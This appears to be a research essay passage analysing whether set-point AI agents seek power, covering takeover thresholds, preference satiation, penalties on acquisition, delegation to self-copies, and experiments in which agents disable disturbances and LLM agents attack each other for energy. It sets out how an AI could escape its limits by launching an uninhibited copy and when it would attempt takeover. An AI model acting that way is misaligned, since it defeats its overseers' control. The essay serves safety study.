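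- Training can offer only small gambles, and caution about $1,000 may not carry over to a chance of ruling the world. Early experiments on language models found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomical ones.

An AI might also seize control to make the future less variable. Forethought finds this a very weak reason to rebel, which slightly higher pay outweighs. But for a homeostatic agent, such as the one in the noise model, reducing variability can be the only motive. In that case, payment helps prevent rebellion only if the agent can use it to lower V.

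### Satisfying cheap preferences

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is closer to the homeostatic picture. Some unintended preferences take little to satisfy. For instance, an AI might want a grader to give its work a high score, and developers could record that score without changing the model they deploy. They would satisfy such a preference as long as they didn't catch the AI undermining their control. The paper compares these preferences to hunger, which isn't a noble motive but is compatible with being a good person, even though almost anyone will steal if that is the only way to eat.

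The rule for when an AI rebels is nearly the one derived above. If developers give it a share U of what it wants most, and it believes with probability q that they will keep doing so, it attempts a takeover only if

$$p > qU$$

For the homeostatic agent, U is 1 − V. With a reserve and complete trust, the threshold is 99.34 per cent. A 5 per cent chance that the overseers will cut the agent off permanently lowers the threshold to 94.4 per cent, a drop nearly four times as large as the one caused by having no reserve. Once a supply is fairly reliable, overseers gain more from keeping their promises than from enlarging the reserve.

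Redwood Research names three ways this can fail: the AI may also have preferences that are hard to satisfy, it may be highly confident of taking over, or it may not believe that the developers will pay. A set-point can be easy or hard to satisfy. Developers can easily guarantee a battery's charge, but they can't guarantee the state of a distant forest or of next century's climate.

Satiation may even make an AI with mixed motives behave worse. If nine-tenths of an AI's unintended motivation is a wish for high scores and one-tenth is a wish for power, satisfying the first leaves the second to drive its behaviour, just as well-fed people who hate their government have more time to organise a revolt. The AI would still risk losing its scores if it got caught, though. An AI that already has most of what it wants may also stop trying after its code fails a few tests, and training it to try harder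 could make it harder to satisfy.

Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. In a test related to the proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice between a guaranteed donation to charity and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own, and it is unclear how far to believe this. Redwood Research calls satiation "not an indefinitely scalable solution" and thinks it is mainly useful for getting honest safety research from AIs that can't yet overpower their developers.

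### Limits inside the objective

A designer can penalize an agent for acquiring resources instead of supplying what it needs. Each way of penalizing acquisition covers only some forms of power.

The simplest limit is a penalty for effort. Suppose ending all outages would take work that counts as 100 days of deprivation. At r = 0.0001, an agent with a reserve would avoid only 66 days of deprivation, so it wouldn't do the work. But the penalty covers only the agent's own exertion. It doesn't discourage gains that take little effort, such as using a password left on a screen or receiving an inheritance, or anything that other people or machines do for the agent. Owners may also want to weaken the penalty. Forethought points out that diminishing returns don't by themselves make an agent lazy, and suggests training AIs to work equally hard whether they are rich or poor.

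A designer might instead give the agent a set-point for what it owns, so that owning too much counts as a deviation, just as eating too much does. An agent that faces exponential outages and can store supplies with almost no penalty (k = 0.000001) stores 18.4 days' supply if it has no such set-point. With a set-point of 5 days' supply and a daily penalty of 0.0001 times the squared difference from it, the agent stores only 6.7 days' supply, so the set-point limits acquisition as intended.

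But the cap on storage raises the agent's residual deviation from 0.00002 to 0.001 a day. At r = 0.0001, this raises the value of ending the outages from 0.2 days of deprivation to about 10, making control fifty times as attractive. The cap also doesn't cover what the agent can use without owning, such as credit, favours, inside information, or a merchant who is afraid to refuse.

Penalties for side effects raise a different problem, which depends on whether they count only the agent's own effects or everyone's. If the agent has a set-point for the forest behind the house, it has a reason both to leave the forest standing and to stop others from felling it, since loggers disturb the forest as frost disturbs the temperature of the living room. An agent told to keep the world as it is may therefore want a good deal of power over it.

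The designer can avoid this by penalising only changes that the agent causes, but must then define what counts as causing a change. For example, it is unclear whether the agent causes a strike if workers walk out after it truthfully tells them what their employer earns. A penalty on actual changes also misses power that the agent has but doesn't use. An agent that could cut off a town's electricity but never does so would incur no penalty for having that ability.

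#### Several needs at once

Supporters of homeostatic AI rely most on giving the agent many needs, so that a huge effort to meet one need disturbs the others. An agent that also has to charge its battery, keep its workshop tidy and answer its owner's questions won't spend a year building walls around a bin of paperclips.

This is a good argument against extreme investment in a means that serves only one need. It is much weaker against means that serve every need, such as money, computing power and influence. Suppose an agent has ten needs, each with the best reserve and a residual deviation of 0.0066 a day. Control over the sources of every outage is worth as much to this agent as avoiding 660 days of deprivation in a single need, compared with 66 days for an agent with one need. The agent with ten needs would therefore take control even if it had to neglect one need completely for 100 days,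 while the agent with one need would not.

Provided that failure means losing all ten supplies, the agent still needs to be 99.34 per cent sure of success before it makes a risky attempt, because the gain and the loss are both ten times as large. An agent with more needs will therefore give up more for safe gains but is just as cautious about gambles.

In the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one reader objected that an agent with several targets can't just maximise one quantity, since that might ruin its chances of reaching the others. Armstrong replied that the agent can combine the targets into one by tracking how far each quantity is above its target and trying to keep the smallest margin above zero. The reader accepted the mathematics but argued that the combined goal is harder to pursue recklessly. Humans care about hundreds of things, many of them entangled, so an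 agent that looks after a large share of them will find it hard to wreck the rest. That seems right if the agent's targets overlap with human needs, but ten set-points for its own batteries would give people no such protection.

### Agents that delegate the work

Any limit on what an agent does itself gives it a reason to have something else act instead. Armstrong argues this for satisficers. A maximiser of some utility U always takes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so expected U is at least as high with a maximiser acting as with a satisficer. A satisficer that can rewrite itself may then find that the easiest way to reach its target is to become a maximiser and let the maximiser work out the details.

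A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so she expects 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9 to get 10, so it expects 9. Before the toss, Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong added the example to *Satisficers want to become maximisers* and noted that a satisficer that commits to a whole strategy in advance would act like a maximiser without rewriting itself.

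The argument must be adapted for a homeostatic planner, which already minimises expected deviation and so would gain nothing by becoming a maximiser in that sense. It also doesn't want a successor that makes as many paperclips as possible. Another reader made this point about an agent that wants between 8 and 11 paperclips, which would strictly prefer not to be replaced by a machine that always wants more. But a homeostatic planner may want a successor that pursues the same set-points without the planner's inhibitions.

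Critics of homeostatic design give the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action mildly unpleasant. Building a fortress around the bin for a tiny increase in certainty isn't worth the effort. But with little effort, the AI can rent a server and copy its own code there without the part that makes it lazy. The copy then works tirelessly to raise the probability of 100 paperclips from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent.

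In the supply example, the agent refused to end the outages because the effort penalty for the work was 100 and the work saved only 66. But it can launch a copy of itself with an effort that counts as 1. If the copy's work counts for nothing, the agent gains 65 overall. To keep it from delegating, the designer must count at least 65 per cent of the copy's effort as the agent's own. The same must hold for anything the copy builds or hires.

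The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page *Can we just make it lazy?* concludes that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." A very lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant would do so. An AI with no particular dislike of work might do the same, because building a harder-working mind is about as easy as doing the job. It also wouldn't mind curing its own laziness if that took little effort.

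A longer page in the If Anyone Builds It supplement argues that training is unlikely to prevent this. Developers could penalise an AI for going too far on practice problems, but the supplement predicts that the resulting laziness would be superficial. It argues that planning to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning to push it only a little and never build anything that pushes harder. It adds that companies are unlikely to try such training because they profit from tenacious agents.

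The commercial point is strong. The point about simplicity is a prediction based on past research, and it applies to some limits more than others. A squared distance from a target is hardly more complicated than a quantity to maximise. But an agent can get around a rule against excessive effort by delegating, and a rule that also covers copies, contractors and later versions of the agent is much more complicated.

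### Replies to the delegation argument

The lazy-agent example works only if three conditions hold. The agent must expect some deviation that a delegate could remove. It must lose less by delegating than it saves. Its objective must also ignore any actions by the delegate that would have restrained the agent if it had taken them itself. Supporters of homeostatic design have responded to all three points.

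The first objection is that delegation requires servers and supervision and leads to mistakes. This challenges the claim that delegating saves more than it loses, but it only increases the estimated loss. In the supply example, the loss has to exceed 66 days of deprivation to keep an agent with a reserve from delegating, and a more capable agent will find it easier to copy itself.

They also say that an agent is responsible for whatever its sub-agents do, and that someone will hold it accountable. If this means legal liability, it is one more expected loss, which depends on the agent's chance of getting caught. The reply is far better if it means that the objective itself counts the sub-agent's acts as the agent's own, because that removes the omission that makes delegation attractive. Designers would still have to define what counts as a sub-agent. A copy on a rented server clearly qualifies,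 but a hired firm or a persuaded official is harder to classify.

One reply, based on plural objectives, is that a powerful agent shouldn't have a single goal, and that a proper sub-agent should respect all of its creator's set-points. Whether the creator has a reason to pass on a set-point depends on what the set-point is about. If the agent cares whether the merchant's property is intact, it loses just as much when its copy robs the merchant as when it does so itself, so it has its own reason to build that concern into the copy. It has no such reason to pass on a dislike of its own exertion or a cap on its own holdings, because the copy's exertion and holdings don't appear in the agent's sum. Delegation therefore tends to remove limits that concern the agent itself while preserving those that concern the state of the world.

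Another reply appeals to diminishing returns. Walls around the bin are one instrumental objective among many, and at some point the agent gains less from building another wall than from attending to something else. This leaves less deviation for a delegate to remove, but it assumes that attention is scarce. With enough copies, the agent can build its walls and pursue its other objectives too. Each additional wall still brings a smaller benefit, but the agent no longer feels the effort it would weigh against that benefit.

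Supporters add that a customer will usually collect the 100 paperclips, after which the agent's task is over and it has no use for a delegate. They also claim only that homeostasis is one of several properties a safe agent needs, and they accept that sub-agents are an important problem. On that view, the lazy agent example shows which other property is missing.

The risk that a copy goes wrong restrains delegation without any special clause. A tireless copy may have a flaw, or may come to compete with the original for the same supply. If the copy works as intended, the agent's deviation falls to zero, but if it goes wrong and takes the supply for good, the agent loses 1 a day forever. Delegating is then a gamble like seizing control, and an agent with the best reserve accepts it only if the copy has less than a 0.66 per cent chance of going wrong. If the agent can switch off a bad copy and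 recover its supply within ten days, however, it will delegate even when the copy has only a 13 per cent chance of working.

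## What agents trained or told to stay in balance have done

The planners considered so far calculate perfectly. Researchers have also trained simulated agents to keep themselves in balance, and put language models in small worlds where energy runs out. Some of these agents prepare for trouble, and some take control of their surroundings. None of them has both a set-point and a store of resources that can grow, so there is little direct evidence about reserves.

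### Preparing for a predictable disturbance

Keramati and Gutkin simulated an older experiment on animals injected with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The experimenters gave a distinctive cue before each daily injection, and the temperature drop shrank to nothing over about eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in response to the cue.

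In the simulation, the agent sees the cue while its temperature is at its set-point, and either starts a warming response or does nothing. The alcohol follows an hour later either way. The reward for each choice is the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Over repeated trials, 500 simulated agents learned on average to choose warming, and the drop in temperature faded as it had in the animals. When the alcohol stopped coming, the agents kept warming themselves for a while, and this alone pushed their temperature above the set-point.

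The agent prepares while in perfect balance, but this 2014 result is weak evidence about acquisition because the agent has only two actions, and neither changes anything outside its body. Keramati and Gutkin's theory does predict that animals will also learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. A rival theory, predictive homeostasis, allows only reflexes such as shivering. *Understanding negative feedback and classical conditioning of autonomic responses in physiological regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2026) argues that learning plays a key role in temperature control when the same challenges recur, because animals readily learn when to expect them.

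*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) found that rewards based on the change in drive worked best, and that adaptive behaviour could emerge from low-level control of an agent's movements. Homeostatic learning had been limited to small problems for years before *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, 2023) extended the method to rich sensory input and continuous movement. In 2024 simulations summarised in the review by Yoshida and colleagues, agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal states. They were not rewarded for moving, but they had to move to reach food.

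These agents learned to maintain a set-point by moving, an ability that is useful for almost any goal. But this falls far short of worrying power-seeking, because an animal that walks to its food and eats it gains no control over the supply.

Yoshida (2025) put a homeostatic agent in a task where the payoffs of its options change over time, to test whether an agent with memory can adapt without a separate mechanism for doing so. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), a conference poster, showed that changing the set-point can suddenly switch the best foraging strategy from one behaviour to another, even in an unchanged environment. This qualifies the noise model's conclusion that the set-point has no effect on the value of resources. That conclusion assumes disturbances are the same size at every set-point, but a house kept at 22 °C loses heat faster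 than one kept at 18 °C and needs more wood.

### A fed agent with a hungry partner

Yoshida and Man tested how a homeostatic agent responds to another agent's needs. They based one simulation on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has all the food and at each step either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy turns low with probability 0.1 per step until the agent eats again. The possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. An episode ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

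In 20 training runs by Yoshida and Man, possessors with a set-point only for their own energy rarely passed food to their partners, so episodes stayed short. Letting possessors see the partner's energy made no difference. They fed their partners only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own.

The possessor neglects its partner because it loses no reward when the partner starves. A possessor that eats at every step is certain to keep its energy high, so its drive never changes and its reward is zero. If the partner starves, the episode ends for both agents, and the reward after that is also zero. A well-fed agent of this kind therefore has no reason to help others, though it doesn't attack them.

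The coupled agents also showed something like a buffer. Possessors that could see their partner's energy learned to pass food mainly when it was needed, while those that couldn't see it passed food often and supplied more than the partner needed. They oversupplied because a wasted meal does the partner no harm, but a missed one leaves it hungry. The partner can't save the excess, however, and in Yoshida and Man's larger grid world the possessor can carry only one meal.

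### Rewarding an agent for predictable surroundings

The clearest cases of control come from agents with a related objective. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for avoiding surprise. During each episode the agent keeps a statistical model p of the states it has visited so far, and its reward for reaching a state s is

$$r = \log p(s)$$

so familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones.

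Berseth and colleagues compared the surprise-minimising agent with two novelty-seeking methods and with agents trained on each game's own objective. In Tetris, blocks pile up unless the player clears them, and a full board is an unusual state. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimising agent no longer lost games, matching an agent that had learned directly from losing. In a shooting game, it learned to dodge fireballs. The novelty-seeking agents got worse at both games with training. These results are averages over six training runs.

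In a third test, enemies chase the agent through a house with a safe room. The doors leading there are in different places each time, so looking for them raises surprise at first. The surprise-minimising agent didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for exploration, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode for much less afterwards. Insulating an attic is the same kind of investment, although here the agent escapes its enemies instead of controlling them.

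Disturbances were essential to these results. Berseth and colleagues estimated how varied the visited states were under different strategies. In Tetris, minimising surprise lowered this measure by 11.9 compared with random play, while seeking novelty raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, minimising surprise lowered it by 2.9 and seeking novelty raised it by 17.2. Random play is already fairly predictable in games like Berzerk, so an agent that minimises surprise has little surprise to remove.

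*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the surprise-minimizing reward, with a weight of 0.12, to the usual reward in an energy simulation, and energy use became more consistent.

### Why low surprise is not a set-point

An agent that minimises surprise resembles a homeostatic agent, and Keramati and Gutkin point out that drive can be read as surprise. The important difference is where the expectations come from. Suppose the model of normal states is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The surprise at a state x is then

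$$-\log p(x) = \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma + \text{constant}$$

If a designer fixes μ and σ, only the first term varies, and it is a squared deviation from a set-point. SMiRL calculates both values from the agent's experience during the episode.

An agent that minimises surprise can settle for bad conditions. Suppose it has spent a day in a room averaging 12 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Warming the room to 20 °C would at first add 8²/2 = 32 to its surprise, so it has no reason to heat the room unless a heated room would be steadier in the long run. An agent with a fixed set-point of 20 °C and the same standard deviation would instead receive a penalty of 32 for leaving the room at 12 °C.

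A surprise-minimiser can also be harder to satisfy than an agent with a fixed set-point. If it stays at its mean apart from random noise, every halving of the noise variance lowers its average surprise by the same amount, ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 per step. For an agent with a fixed set-point and squared deviations, each halving saves only half as much as the one before. Unless the variance has a lower limit above zero, or the states are discrete, the surprise-minimiser always has a reason to make its surroundings steadier. Its behaviour may therefore be more extreme than a set-point would motivate.

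Designers can give SMiRL something like a set-point by starting its history with states they want. Berseth and colleagues did this in Tetris with an arrangement of blocks, such as a box or a checkerboard, and the agent tried to reproduce it.

### Finding moving objects and stopping them

An agent that sees only part of its world can avoid surprise by looking away, which is the dark-room problem again. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, therefore rewarded agents for having steady beliefs about the whole world, including the parts out of view. Let $q_t$ be the agent's current belief about the state of its surroundings, and $\bar q$ the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. The reward is

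$$r_t = \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log \bar q - \log q_t\big]$$

The first term is high when the current belief resembles earlier ones. The second favours uncertain beliefs, which encourages some exploration. In the paper's illustration, an agent chopping wood loses sight of a goat, so it finds the goat and fences it in.

One test world has two rooms, one with five moving particles and one empty. The agent sees only a small area around it and can permanently stop a particle by tagging it. Agents with different rewards behaved very differently.

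| What the reward favours | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Familiar observations (SMiRL) | Often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving |
| New information about the surroundings | Found the particles and watched them |
| Steady beliefs | Found the particles and stopped them |

Rhinehart and colleagues found similar differences in two 3D worlds. Agents rewarded for steady beliefs froze a bouncing box, and in a shooting arena they turned around looking for monsters and shot them. The agents never received the game's score, but the monsters were worth shooting because they moved unpredictably. The results come from three training runs per method, with 50 test episodes each.

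This experiment is the strongest evidence that an agent can learn to remove disturbances simply to keep things steady. But it makes removal easy, because tagging takes one step, always works, lasts for the rest of the episode and meets no resistance. If tagging took more effort and carried risks, an agent might leave many of the particles alone.

The objective also covers everything that the agent's model represents. An agent with a single set-point for its own energy would ignore the bouncing box unless the box affected its energy. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this objective in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, and that an agent among living things might trap or destroy them unless it expected cooperation to reduce uncertainty better. A homeostatic agent would have this reason to act only against things that disturb its set-points.

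### Language models told to hold a target

In *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024, still being revised in November 2025), Pihlakas and Pyykkö argued that safety research on reinforcement learning had neglected goals with an upper limit. They built eight test environments covering themes such as homeostasis, balancing several objectives, diminishing returns, sustainability and sharing resources between agents. The related BioBlue tests check whether language models hold a target or drift into maximising.

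An agent in such a test can gather too much because it has lost track of the target, or because it understands the target and is preparing for a shortage. Suppose a model has to keep a battery at 50 per cent. If it charges the battery to 90 per cent although nothing threatens the supply, it has failed to pursue the set-point, but a model that holds the battery at 50 per cent and fills a warehouse with spares is pursuing the set-point competently.

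A score based only on deviation detects an agent that has lost track of its target, but gives a perfect score to one that stays on target while stockpiling resources. A test of power-seeking therefore has to measure what the agent holds outside the regulated variable and check whether that amount changes with the risk of shortage. If the supply becomes completely reliable and storage requires some upkeep, a competent agent lets its stock run down, while an agent that has lost track of its target has no particular reason to.

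### Language models in a world where energy runs out

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents with no target in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that compete for food. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. Each food source gives 50 units. Agents can share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt describes these rules but includes no instruction to survive.

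In the harshest test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude-3.5-Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

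Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, too few to support much. If the added sentence had no effect, a gap at least as large as five attacks in six versus one in six would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. A model that attacks in 40 per cent of cases would make no attacks in six trials about 5 per cent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked in this test.

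In another test, the researchers told each agent to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the only path led through poison, and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for four of the models. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still complied every time. Refusing to enter the poison doesn't prove that a model values survival for its own sake, because it may have concluded that it would die before delivering the treasure.

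In a world with two rich patches of food and a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Stopping looks like satiation, but standing still uses half as much energy as moving, so an agent trying to maximize its energy might also rest whenever no food was near.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how hard these agents are to interpret. An agent with 343 units, enough to stand still for 343 steps, could see ten food sources. It wrote that it was prioritising "systematic energy accumulation", then chose to stay where it was. Without a set-point to measure against, we can't tell whether the agent was hoarding, as its words suggest, or was content with what it had, as its choice to stay suggests.

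Developers have since released far more capable models than those in this study. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the behaviour comes from real goals or from patterns in the human writing the models learned from.

### An experiment that would measure reserves

None of these studies varied the discount factor, the disturbance rate, the cost of storage or the sensor noise and then measured how large a reserve the agent built. A few varied related conditions. Berseth and colleagues made two shooting games harder, which made the benefit of adding their reward clearer, and Masumori and Ikegami compared plentiful food with none. The MONA camera experiments varied the horizon but measured whether the agent blocked the camera.

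The supply example, with exponential outages and one step per day, could serve as the missing experiment. The agent can buy larder space at a one-off price of 1 per unit. It can also end all outages permanently by accepting a stated number of steps without supply. The experimenter varies one setting at a time and records how much space the agent buys and the most steps without supply it will accept. The reserve formula gives these predictions.

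| Setting | Reserve, in steps' supply | Most deprivation accepted to end outages, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0 | 2.0 |
| γ = 0.999 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| γ = 0.9999 | 9.2 | 11 |
| γ = 0.999, outages twice as frequent | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| γ = 0.999, upkeep of 0.001 per unit per step | 3.2 | 10 |

(The last column is for an agent that hasn't yet bought any space.)

The first row shows that such a test can mislead when run with ordinary settings. A discount factor of 0.99 per step is common, and Rhinehart and colleagues used it, with episodes of only 100 steps in the two-room world. An agent with either that discount factor or that horizon wouldn't buy a reserve in this experiment. A researcher might attribute the missing reserve to satiation, when the discounting or the short horizon alone would explain it.

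To test sensor noise, the experimenter could add random error to the larder's gauge. If the error has a standard deviation of two steps' supply, the best reserve at γ = 0.999 rises by about one step's supply, because overestimating the stock does more harm than underestimating it by the same amount. The experimenter could also offer to sell the agent a better gauge and see how much it will pay.

A trained agent may fail to match these numbers because the theory is wrong or because it hasn't learned the task. A computer can solve a small world like this one exactly, so the experimenter can check the theory's predictions before training anything. The agent should also pass two simpler tests: refusing an extra meal when it is full, and no longer spending resources on storage once the outages have ended for good. A language model should be able to state its target and how far it currently is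 from it before anyone interprets what it stores.

The last row of the table would be especially informative because upkeep makes the agent's reserve smaller but increases how much it will give up to end the outages. An experimenter who measured only the reserve would conclude that upkeep had made the agent more modest.
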